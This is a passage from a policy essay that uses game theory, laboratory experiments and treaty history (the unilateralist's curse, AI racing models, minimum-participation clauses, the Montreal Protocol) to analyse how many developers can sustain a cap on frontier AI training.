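If a chipmaker refuses to serve anyone training above the ceiling, all its customers become less likely to break the cap, but if it drops the refusal, they all become more likely to do so at the same time. One breach can also cause others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced firms can both pause while they are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but they race once they are well past it. A large breach could therefore leave the remaining developers with little reason to hold back.

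### The most optimistic judge

A developer may break a cap in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and takes the step if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, no one should take the step, but one large overestimate is enough for someone to take it. The most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and that member's estimate is likely to be higher in a larger group.

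The breach formula also gives the chance of a mistake if p is now the chance that one sincere judge gets the answer wrong. Suppose that crossing the ceiling has a true value of −1, and that the judges' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and no bias towards action. Suppose also that no judge is selfish or reckless. A single judge would wrongly cross 16% of the time. The chance that at least one crosses is about half with four judges and 97% with twenty, although the average of the twenty estimates would almost never be positive.

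One historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to pool evidence before deciding. But that can be slow, the parties may not know who else could act, and people often still disagree after sharing all the facts. Sharing evidence can also be dangerous, because a developer's evidence that it can exceed the cap safely may include the methods that would let others exceed it.

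A member can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It asks what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Sensible bidders reason this way at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. If the true value is drawn from a normal distribution around zero, with the same spread as the errors, each of two members should act only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. But the method requires an estimate of how many others could act, and few people can do the calculation for a real decision.

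The remaining approach is for members to keep their own opinions but hand over the decision. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. With five judges and the same numbers as before, someone crosses wrongly 58% of the time if each decides alone, but 3% if they vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

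A cap with an agreed procedure for raising the ceiling also replaces many separate judgments with one joint decision. If sixteen of twenty developers accept the procedure and vote, a wrong majority among them is very unlikely, but the other four still decide for themselves. The chance that at least one developer wrongly crosses the ceiling falls from 97% to about 50%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the four that did not join.

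Deferring to a group also raises problems. If developers defer to national laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears among nations, since the most optimistic government will allow what the others forbid. Limiting the vote to developers able to cross the ceiling tilts the result towards crossing, since it leaves out those that never acquired the ability because they thought crossing unwise. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding any participant that intends to cross the ceiling whatever the outcome of the vote, but exclusion would not stop it from doing so.

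Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress began with people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, agrees with the critics and notes that people often invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. The objection is convincing where others can reverse a mistake or limit the damage. It is weaker if one system above the cap could cause a permanent disaster, because many good decisions in the past would not make up for one such mistake.

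### Racing to the precipice

More developers can also make each one less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

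In the simplest setting, no team knows anyone's skill, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The loss is ε/n, the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1. Adding a team leaves the gain the same but reduces the loss, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its own system would do. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en.

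If each team knows only its own skill x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks to make up for their lack of skill. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and it chooses s equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. Adding teams shrinks this lead on average, which reduces safety.

With e at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

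| What teams know | Range of skill (μ) | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nobody's skill | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 5 | 3% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

When skill matters little, adding teams makes disaster more likely whatever the teams know. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk. Only weak teams cut safety in that setting, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues present this as the exception to their general result. The reduction in risk does not last as more teams join, because the skill level below which a team cuts safety also rises, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five and 5.5 with ten.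 With ten teams, every team in the example cuts safety.

The race is never safer when developers have information about skill than when they have none, and it is usually more dangerous. This is a problem for a cap, because enforcing one requires measurement. Comparing models by their prediction error, as Pachocki proposes, would also show developers how close their rivals are. Auditors could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a company is under the cap.

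In this model only the winner's system does harm, so an added team raises the risk only by changing how the teams behave. The breach formula holds behavior fixed, and an added developer raises the risk by being one more that could break the cap. A real cap would probably face both effects, with p rising as n rises.

In the main version of Gan's model, extra companies add no danger if the common pace stays the same, so any increase in risk comes from stronger incentives to race. The modeled chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The share of computing power that each company uses for capability research rises from 11% to 50% and then to 95%, the highest the model allows. In another version, where each added company brings its own danger, companies may race less hard once there are more than three, but total risk still rises with each company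 up to five, the largest number tested.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose total resources stay fixed as they are divided among more firms. The firms put more into speed and less into safety, and beyond a critical market size they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. The paper finds that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues likewise consider mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Merging two companies does more than getting them to sign the same agreement, because it also removes the rivalry between them.

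### Imitation in groups of different sizes

Developers may copy what seems to work for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses a model from evolutionary game theory to study whether AI researchers will follow voluntary ethics guidelines. The model divides a population of 100 into groups of up to 20. Everyone starts with an endowment of 1. Cooperators give up a fraction c of it, and a group succeeds if enough of its members cooperate. If the group fails, then with probability r every member loses a fraction m of the endowment. Each member then compares results with someone chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that person if the person did better. A mutation rate of 10% represents error and experimentation.

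A population can end up with only defectors, only cooperators, or a mixture of the two. In many cases both the mixture and universal defection are stable, and chance determines where the population spends most of its time. LaCroix and Mohseni prove that, other things equal, larger groups always weaken the tendency to cooperate.

A member's choice affects the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short. Suppose half the population cooperates and a group succeeds if at least half its members cooperate. For the group sizes that LaCroix and Mohseni compare, the chance that one member's choice decides the outcome is 50% in a group of two, 38% in a group of five, 25% in a group of ten and 18% in a group of twenty. If failure reduces each member's payoff by 0.5 on average, the expected benefit of cooperating is at most 0.25 for a member of the group of two and 0.09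 for a member of the group of twenty.

A cap on a weakest-link danger works only if every member of the group keeps it. If half the population cooperates, the chance that all the others in a member's group do too is 6% in a group of five and about one in 500,000 in a group of twenty. If 98% of the population cooperates, the chance in a group of twenty is 68%. A universal cap might therefore survive once almost everyone keeps it but be unable to start in a divided industry.

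LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small, decentralized groups, such as individual laboratories and professional bodies, over a single set of principles for the whole world. This suits research ethics better than it suits a cap. In their model, a group that fails harms only itself, and successful groups set an example for the rest. But if one system anywhere can harm everyone, all the groups have to succeed. Twenty groups that each have a 95% chance of success have only a 36% chance of all succeeding. Another of their results applies to a cap more easily. People cooperate more when they have to give up less to do so and when they believe that failure would be likely and severe. Cooperation in the model depends on the danger that participants perceive, so a developer that thinks the cap is unnecessary behaves as if the danger did not exist.

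### Noticing a breach and knowing who did it

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) gave several reasons why cooperation between states becomes harder as their number grows. The first is that an understanding is harder to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union reached one during the Cuban missile crisis, but in 1914 each government had to work out the interests and likely reactions of many more governments. A larger group is also more likely to contain a state that cares little about the future, cannot control its own agencies, or cannot tell whether others are keeping their word.

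Retaliation also becomes less precise as the number of developers grows. Between two developers, the penalty falls only on the one that cheated. If one of twenty cheats and another responds by breaking the cap, the response endangers the eighteen that did nothing wrong and may lead them to break it as well. The cheater is also harder to identify, since an illicit model that turns up on the market could have come from any of nineteen rivals instead of just one.

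Oye thought institutions could solve part of the problem by defining violations clearly, sharing information and punishing only the violator. His example was CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries agreed on a list of militarily useful goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union. The list settled what counted as a breach, so members did not have to retaliate over sales it permitted. Another solution is to cooperate in smaller groups, which usually makes agreement easier but reduces the gains. Oye pointed out that this does not work for a strategic embargo, because a single outside supplier can provide the missing technology.

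More developers also means more observers, because rivals study one another's products, hire one another's staff and use many of the same suppliers. If each rival has a 10% chance of noticing a given breach, the chance that at least one notices is 27% with four developers and 86% with twenty. But false suspicions also increase. If each developer has a 1% chance per year of wrongly suspecting any particular rival, a group of twenty will accuse between three and four innocent developers a year, while at the 2% breach rate a real breach happens only once every two and a half years. Requiring two independent reports cuts wrongful accusations to about one every three years and still catches 58% of breaches. With four developers, the same rule would catch only 3%.

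A large group can detect cheating better than a small one, provided its members watch independently and pool what they find. But each member has a reason not to watch, because one good observer is enough for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer found that free riding was worst in this situation, with each person waiting for someone else to contribute. Signatories can avoid this by paying jointly for an inspectorate.

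## Minimum-participation clauses and the holdout's bargaining power

A treaty can discourage free riding with a minimum-participation clause, under which it binds nobody until a stated number or share of actors has joined. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a 2001 analysis in which Rutz found that only a negligible number of environmental treaties lacked such a clause.

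Suppose that in the ten-developer example the cap takes effect only once all ten have signed. A developer then gets 13 if it signs along with the others and 0 if it refuses, because without its signature the cap binds nobody. Without the clause, it could have refused to sign and gotten 18 while the other nine followed the cap. The clause removes that option, so all ten sign.

A lower minimum works the same way, as long as it is at least four. If the clause requires seven signatories and exactly seven sign, each signatory gets 7 and would get 0 by leaving. Each of the three outsiders gets 14 and would get 9 by joining, so the coalition ends up with as many members as the clause requires.

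A clause that puts the cap into force only if everyone signs also removes the risk of signing alone. A developer gives up 7 only if the other nine have signed too, and otherwise loses nothing. In the weakest-link case, a developer without such a clause had to be 89% sure of each of the others. With the clause, it doesn't need that confidence to sign, although it still has to trust the others to comply once the cap is in force. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article on treaty ratification, likewise presents these clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate.

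Signing is less attractive when the clause requires only seven of the ten developers, because a developer does better outside if seven others sign anyway. Each may therefore wait for the others to sign. If all ten decide at the same time and each signs with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 67%, and seven or more sign only 57% of the time. The average payoff is 5.7, compared with 13 under the stricter clause.

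### When one developer refuses

Now suppose nine developers have signed and the tenth refuses. Under the clause there is no cap and everyone gets 0. But the nine can write a new agreement with the same ceiling and get 11 each. The tenth therefore doesn't believe their threat to abandon the cap, so it stays out and gets 18.

A second developer can then reason the same way, and others can follow until only the stable coalition of four is left, or eight if the developers are farsighted. In either case, a clause that members can freely rewrite does not make the coalition any more stable.

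The holdout can also demand payment for joining. Its restraint would be worth 2 to each of the other nine developers, or 18 in total, while joining would lower its own payoff by 5. If each of the nine pays it 1, each of them gets 12 instead of 11, and the holdout gets 22 instead of 18. Once the holdout has refused, everyone gains from this deal, but the prospect of payment gives all ten developers another reason to refuse.

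When safety is a weakest-link good, the threat to abandon the cap is believable, so a tenth developer with the same payoffs as the others signs. A tenth developer that sees little danger may not. If it values the safety at 5 instead of 20, signing would leave it 2 worse off, so its refusal is sincere. The other nine would each gain 13 from its signature and could together pay up to 117 for it, which gives bargaining power to the developer that wants the cap least.

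Another gap in ordinary clauses is that they govern only the start of a treaty. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force, unless its text provides otherwise. A state could therefore ratify a cap, wait for it to take effect and then withdraw, leaving the rest bound. To keep every member decisive, the cap would have to lapse whenever membership fell below the threshold, though the remaining members could still revive it.

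### Choosing the number

Actors that hope to free ride can still have reason to accept such a clause if they choose the threshold before anyone knows who will be a member. Suppose the ten developers choose a threshold, m, in this way. Each has an m in 10 chance of being a member, with a payoff of 2m − 7, and otherwise gets 2m. The expected payoff is 2m − 0.7m, or 1.3m, which is highest when m is 10. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) use this reasoning in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* to show that players who care only about their own earnings will vote for the most efficient coalition size.

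Even a developer that plans to stay out wants a high participation threshold for the others, because it gains more when more of them restrain themselves. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) examines why countries agree to minimum-participation clauses. In its model, countries set the threshold unanimously before deciding whether to join, and participation is higher than it would be without a clause.

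The remaining dispute is over who gets to stay out. A developer that is sure it will be the one left out prefers a threshold of nine, which gives it 18, to a threshold of ten, which gives it 13. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) analyses this problem among unequal countries. Requiring every country to join would be efficient, but the paper finds equilibria in which the rule lets at least one country free ride. This can happen when a country has bargaining power in the negotiation over the threshold.

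A high threshold is also fragile if some developers would refuse on any terms. The table gives the average payoff per developer when each of the ten independently has the stated chance of being unwilling. In this calculation, exactly the required number join if enough are willing, and otherwise the cap fails for good.

| Chance that a developer is unwilling | All 10 required | 9 required | 8 required | 7 required |
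|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 5% | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

A 5% chance of refusal is enough to make nine a better requirement than ten. Requiring eight is always close to the best choice in the table, except when every developer is certain to be willing. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, similarly found that the best ratification level for a greenhouse gas treaty was reasonably robust to changes in circumstances. They also found that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects.

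That second result contradicts most of the theory of free riding, but the table's assumptions suggest one way it can happen. If each developer has a 10% chance of being unwilling to join, at least 80% of them will be willing 93% of the time in a group of ten and 99.9% of the time in a group of a hundred. The larger group loses this advantage if the clause requires everyone to join, because all hundred developers would be willing less than once in 30,000 attempts.

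Harstad's *Flexible Integration* concludes that the best symmetric arrangement for cooperation among members of a union has two thresholds. Nobody takes part below the lower one, and everyone must take part above the upper one. A government could impose such a rule on its own companies, making a cap compulsory once most had accepted it, but nobody can impose it on sovereign states that have not agreed to it beforehand.

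### What people do when someone stays out

In theory, the remaining members go ahead without a holdout whenever they gain by doing so. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) found that they often do not. Groups of four played twenty rounds. In each round, players received 20 points each, and every point put into a common pool gave each of the four players 0.4 points, or 0.65 in another version. Players first said whether they were willing to commit to contributing all their points. Those who were willing learned how many they were, then voted on whether to go ahead. If all of them voted yes, the commitment became binding and they shared a fee of 2 points, while anyone outside could still contribute nothing.

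When three of the four players were willing in the 0.4 version, going ahead would have given them about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player could have collected 44. The three went ahead in only 23% of these cases. In the 0.65 version, they would have earned about 38 points each instead of 20, but still went ahead only 37% of the time. When all four were willing, they went ahead 69% of the time in the 0.4 version and 91% in the 0.65 version. Of the agreements that formed, 83% included everyone in the 0.4 version and 68% in the 0.65 version.

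A threat that looks empty in theory may therefore be real, since people will give up money to avoid being exploited. Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections by a dislike of unequal outcomes. But one vote was enough to reject an agreement. If the three participants voted independently, the figures of 23% and 37% imply that each accepted 61% or 72% of the time, so most were willing to put up with a free rider. The same four people also met again in the next round, so they had a reason to reject an agreement now to draw in the fourth player later. That reason may be weaker for developers negotiating a cap, who may not get twenty attempts.

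McEvoy and colleagues let the players choose the threshold. They put 72 people into groups of six for twenty rounds. Each player could keep 10 points or contribute them, and in the basic version a contribution gave 4.5 points to everyone in the group. The players first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and the most popular number won. They then decided one by one whether to join. Each could see how many others had joined or refused, so players knew when the agreement depended on their decision.

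In half the sessions, every contribution was useful. In the other half, only the first three were, so the most efficient agreement let three people keep their points.

| | All six contributions useful | Only three contributions useful |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the efficient threshold | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Agreements that formed under that threshold | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
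| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 85% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

A threshold of six almost always worked once the players had chosen it. A threshold of three failed about half the time, although in the basic version each member would have earned 13.5 points instead of 10. In 18 of the 31 failures, the people who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three. They apparently wanted such an agreement, provided that others contributed. Groups in this half of the experiment also chose a threshold of six in 31 rounds, even though the last three contributions would be wasted. Giving half the group a return of 5 points and the rest 4 made no significant difference to earnings.

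These results support a clause that requires everyone to join before the agreement takes effect, when everyone's restraint is useful. McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5% with 22% to 60.5% in three earlier experiments, including one by Kosfeld and colleagues, that had similar incentives but no such thresholds. The comparison is loose because the designs differed in other ways too.

Gerber and colleagues tested the credibility problem more directly by comparing three rules in groups of four. One required all four players, another required three, and the last started with four but fell back to three if that failed. The fallback should tempt a selfish player to refuse at first, because a full agreement paid everyone 1.6 times their starting money, while a three-member agreement paid its members 1.2 times and the outsider 2.2 times. Even so, overall efficiency was highest under the two rules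 that began by requiring everyone, and the rule requiring three produced no more agreements than the rule requiring four.

A substantial share of groups formed three-member agreements when the rules allowed it, so people were more tolerant of a free rider than in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that players who had joined got no separate vote on whether to go ahead after seeing that someone had stayed out.

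*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009) reports a one-shot experiment in which players often failed to coordinate, and thresholds imposed by the experimenters were ineffective at best and often counterproductive. Thresholds probably worked better elsewhere partly because players repeated the game and had information about others' choices. Treaty negotiators have plenty of information about who has ratified. But a company's board answers to shareholders, and it may be less willing than a laboratory subject to give up a large gain because a rival is getting a larger one.

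### Four treaties

Treaty drafters have used counts, shares and lists of names, and the choice has determined who could hold a treaty up.

| Treaty | Requirement for entry into force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 parties with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 | In force since January 1989; every UN member state has joined |
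| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialized countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force since February 2005; its last emission targets ended in 2020 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with at least an estimated 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | In force since November 2016; the United States left for a second time in January 2026 |
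| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states named in an annex | Not in force; nine of the 44 are missing |

If an agreement takes effect only when its members account for a minimum share of the total, any actor whose share is larger than the remainder has a veto. The Montreal Protocol required two-thirds of consumption, so a group of countries with more than a third could have blocked it. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a separate reason to join.

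The Kyoto Protocol shows how one country's refusal to join can give another a veto. The protocol could take effect without countries that produced up to 45% of the relevant emissions, so neither the United States, with 36%, nor Russia, with 17%, could block it alone. After President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, only 9 percentage points of that margin remained, and Russia's participation became indispensable. Australia's environment minister, quoted by Kosfeld and colleagues, said at the time that he did not think the protocol would "succeed without the United States".

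Russia used its position to win concessions. In late 2001 it obtained nearly double its allowance of credits for managing its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect three months later. The other countries had carried on without the United States, much as the nine developers would without their holdout, and then had to offer concessions to the next country whose ratification they needed.

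The Paris Agreement came into force less than a year after its adoption. It could do so without countries responsible for up to 45% of emissions. No single country emitted that much, so none had a veto. States also had little reason to resist, because each sets its own target. When the United States withdrew, the agreement stayed in force for everyone else, as treaties normally do.

The drafters of the test ban instead named every state whose ratification they required. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that these are the 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations. The treaty will take effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies, according to the same organization's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. A conference declaration published by Japan's Ministry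 of Foreign Affairs lists 178 ratifications, but only 35 are from the 44 required states. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Nine required ratifications were still missing in the last days of August 2026, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported.

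Each of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban can block it until all of them have ratified, and can withdraw a ratification it has already given. Russia did so in 2023, raising the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. The American Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, rejected the test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and that rejection was enough by itself to keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere.

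Most states refrain from nuclear tests anyway, and a provisional secretariat already runs the monitoring network, so the nine holdouts get much of the test-ban treaty's benefit without the legal obligation. States could have avoided giving them a veto by naming fewer countries that had to ratify. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty named only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which all wanted it, and required ratification by any forty other states. It came into force in two years, but France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992.

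### Thresholds for an AI cap

A cap that took effect once a set number of companies had signed would be easy to administer, but it would count all companies equally. Ten small companies that could never reach the ceiling might meet a threshold of ten without improving safety. To make the leaders' signatures necessary, either the threshold would have to be too high to meet without every one of them, or the count would have to be limited to companies near the ceiling, in which case someone would have to decide which companies those are.

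A threshold based on advanced chips would give more weight to actors that can train dangerous models. Suppose five companies own 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the chips. If the cap takes effect once companies with two-thirds of the chips have joined, only the largest company has a veto. At 80% the two largest each have one, and at 90% the three largest do. The two smallest could block the cap at 90% only if both refused to join.

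However, several leading AI developers rent most of their computing power, so a rule based on chip ownership would give the veto to the companies they rent from. The parties would also need to fix a date for measuring the shares, as Montreal and Kyoto did, to stop anyone from changing the result by buying or moving chips. Kyoto's base year was recent enough for national emissions, even though it was seven years old when negotiators adopted the protocol. The number of AI chips grows much faster, so shares from even two years earlier might identify the wrong actors.

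Naming states in the clause would be the clearest way to ensure that the cap takes effect only if the most important governments join. If it required both the United States and China, neither would have to fear being bound without the other. But either could demand concessions in return for ratifying, on trade or on matters unrelated to AI, and a change of government could revive those demands. Each additional state named could hold up the treaty in the same way, while a state that could reach the ceiling but wasn't named could stay outside the cap without preventing it from taking effect.

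The threshold is most credible when members would gain nothing by going ahead with fewer. In the ten-developer example that threshold is four, and a threshold of ten would invite a developer to hold out and see whether the others go ahead anyway. If one system above the ceiling is enough for a disaster, the most credible threshold is the number of developers able to build one. A rule naming the states that host those developers would fit this case better than a list of 44 states or a simple count, at least while there are only a few such states. It would not help with developers that no state controls.

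### Promises to stop if others stop

Companies can create an informal threshold without a treaty by each promising to stop if the others do. Ten such promises resemble a clause requiring ten signatures, except that all ten would be kept even if every developer continued, because no one's condition would have been met. States solve this problem by ratifying in advance, so that the obligation begins for all of them on the same day. Companies would need a similar arrangement, such as a common starting date that applies once all of them have publicly accepted it.

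When developers promise to stop under different conditions, some stopping can lead others to follow. Suppose three of ten developers will stop regardless, four will stop once three others have, and the last three will each stop only after all nine others have. The first three stop and the next four follow, but the last three don't, because each is waiting for the other two. All three would accept an agreement in which all ten stop simultaneously, so a stalled chain does not prove that anyone is unwilling to stop.

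A promise may also have a condition that nobody can meet. "If everyone else stops" could refer to four American rivals, every company with a frontier model, or every group in the world with enough chips. Under the widest reading, a company can make the promise expecting never to have to keep it. A useful promise specifies who else must stop, what they must stop doing, and what evidence would be enough to show that they have stopped.

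OpenAI has published two kinds of conditions. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise depends on a rival's success and values, which OpenAI would presumably judge for itself. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks, allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

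The provision in the 2025 framework resembles a treaty that lapses when one member leaves. If every developer adopted it and believed that the others would really loosen their rules in response, each would have a reason not to loosen its own first. But the provision would also let the least careful developer release all the others from their commitments, even if that developer had made none itself. A promise that lapsed only when a named rival abandoned its own commitment would keep some of the deterrent without giving that power to every outsider.

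## The Montreal Protocol and its trade measures against non-members

Once a treaty has taken effect, a minimum-participation clause has no effect on the countries still outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, added penalties for staying out and, from 1990, payments for poorer countries that joined.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, break down ozone, and a ton of them does the same damage wherever it escapes. Each country could therefore hope that the others would give up CFCs while it kept using them. The original protocol required industrialized members to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it by half. Later changes replaced the cut with a ban and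 added other chemicals.

### Article 4 and Article 5

Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with non-members. Under the 1987 wording, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, each member had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members by January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-members. They had five years to decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members, and could not offer new subsidies or credit for equipment that would help non-members produce the chemicals.

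The original text barred only developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993. The amended article, also published by UNEP, bars every member from doing so. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the ban on goods made with CFCs was never introduced because experts judged it impracticable.

A non-member could trade as if it had joined if it proved with data that it was complying in full, so the trade measures penalized failing to comply rather than failing to join. The amended text also treats a country as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a country cannot accept the easy early limits, refuse the later ones and keep all its trading rights.

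Article 5 allowed developing countries that used less than 300 grams of the chemicals per person a year to delay their cuts by ten years. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all qualified. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in these four countries would double 1986 CFC production even if they followed the rules. China alone, with 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 metric tons a year and still qualified, which is more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s.

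### The Multilateral Fund, China and India

China and India stayed out of the protocol at first. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of its CFCs, and the two governments thought rich countries should pay for the solution. Both had also invested in making CFCs, and by 1989 China had twelve factories and India had four. India also feared having to buy substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

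The members met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty. The 60 countries that had joined already accounted for over 90% of production and consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, nevertheless told them that the protocol could not be meaningful without incentives for newly industrializing countries, two of which together had over a third of the world's people. The members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs of compliance in developing countries, and they strengthened the provisions on sharing technology.

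The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. Britain pledged at least $9 million, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Chinese and Indian delegations announced a day apart that they would recommend joining, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. China acceded in June 1991, and members raised the Fund to $200 million that month, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined a year later. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in 1997, and in 2009 the protocol became the first UN environmental treaty that every member state had ratified. In 2023 members gave the Fund just under $1 billion, its largest replenishment up to then, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

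Pfluger concludes that the Fund's payments mattered more to China and India than the threat of sanctions. A trade penalty has little direct effect on producers that don't trade. Chinese refrigerator makers sold abroad and needed access to members' markets, but the foam industry sold mainly at home and changed because the Fund paid for the change. In India, two-thirds of the businesses using the chemicals were small or informal, and the government was not sure how to find them. India joined both for the aid and to avoid sanctions.

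### From free riding to tipping

In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett counts the protocol among the few treaties that changed how states behave. In Barrett's account, the trade measures turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, each new member reduced the market open to the countries still outside, until they had little choice but to join.

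The ten-developer example shows the same effect. As before, a developer that keeps the cap gives up 7, and each of the ten, including that developer, gains 2. Suppose each signatory also imposes a loss of 1 on every outsider without losing anything itself, for instance by refusing to trade with outsiders.

| Developers that have already joined | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
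| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 13 |

Once five developers have joined, a sixth loses nothing by joining, and each one after that gains by joining. Full membership is then stable, because a developer that leaves a group of ten gets a payoff of 9 instead of 13. Without the penalties, it would get 18 by leaving.

Apart from the penalties, joining leaves a developer 5 worse off, so a developer gains by joining only when the number of signatories multiplied by the penalty each imposes exceeds 5. Three signatories are enough if each imposes a loss of 2, but even nine are too few if each imposes only 0.5. Penalties can't persuade the first developer to join, because there are no signatories yet to impose them. The coalition of four from the section on free riding also stays at four, since a fifth developer gets 4 outside and 3 inside.

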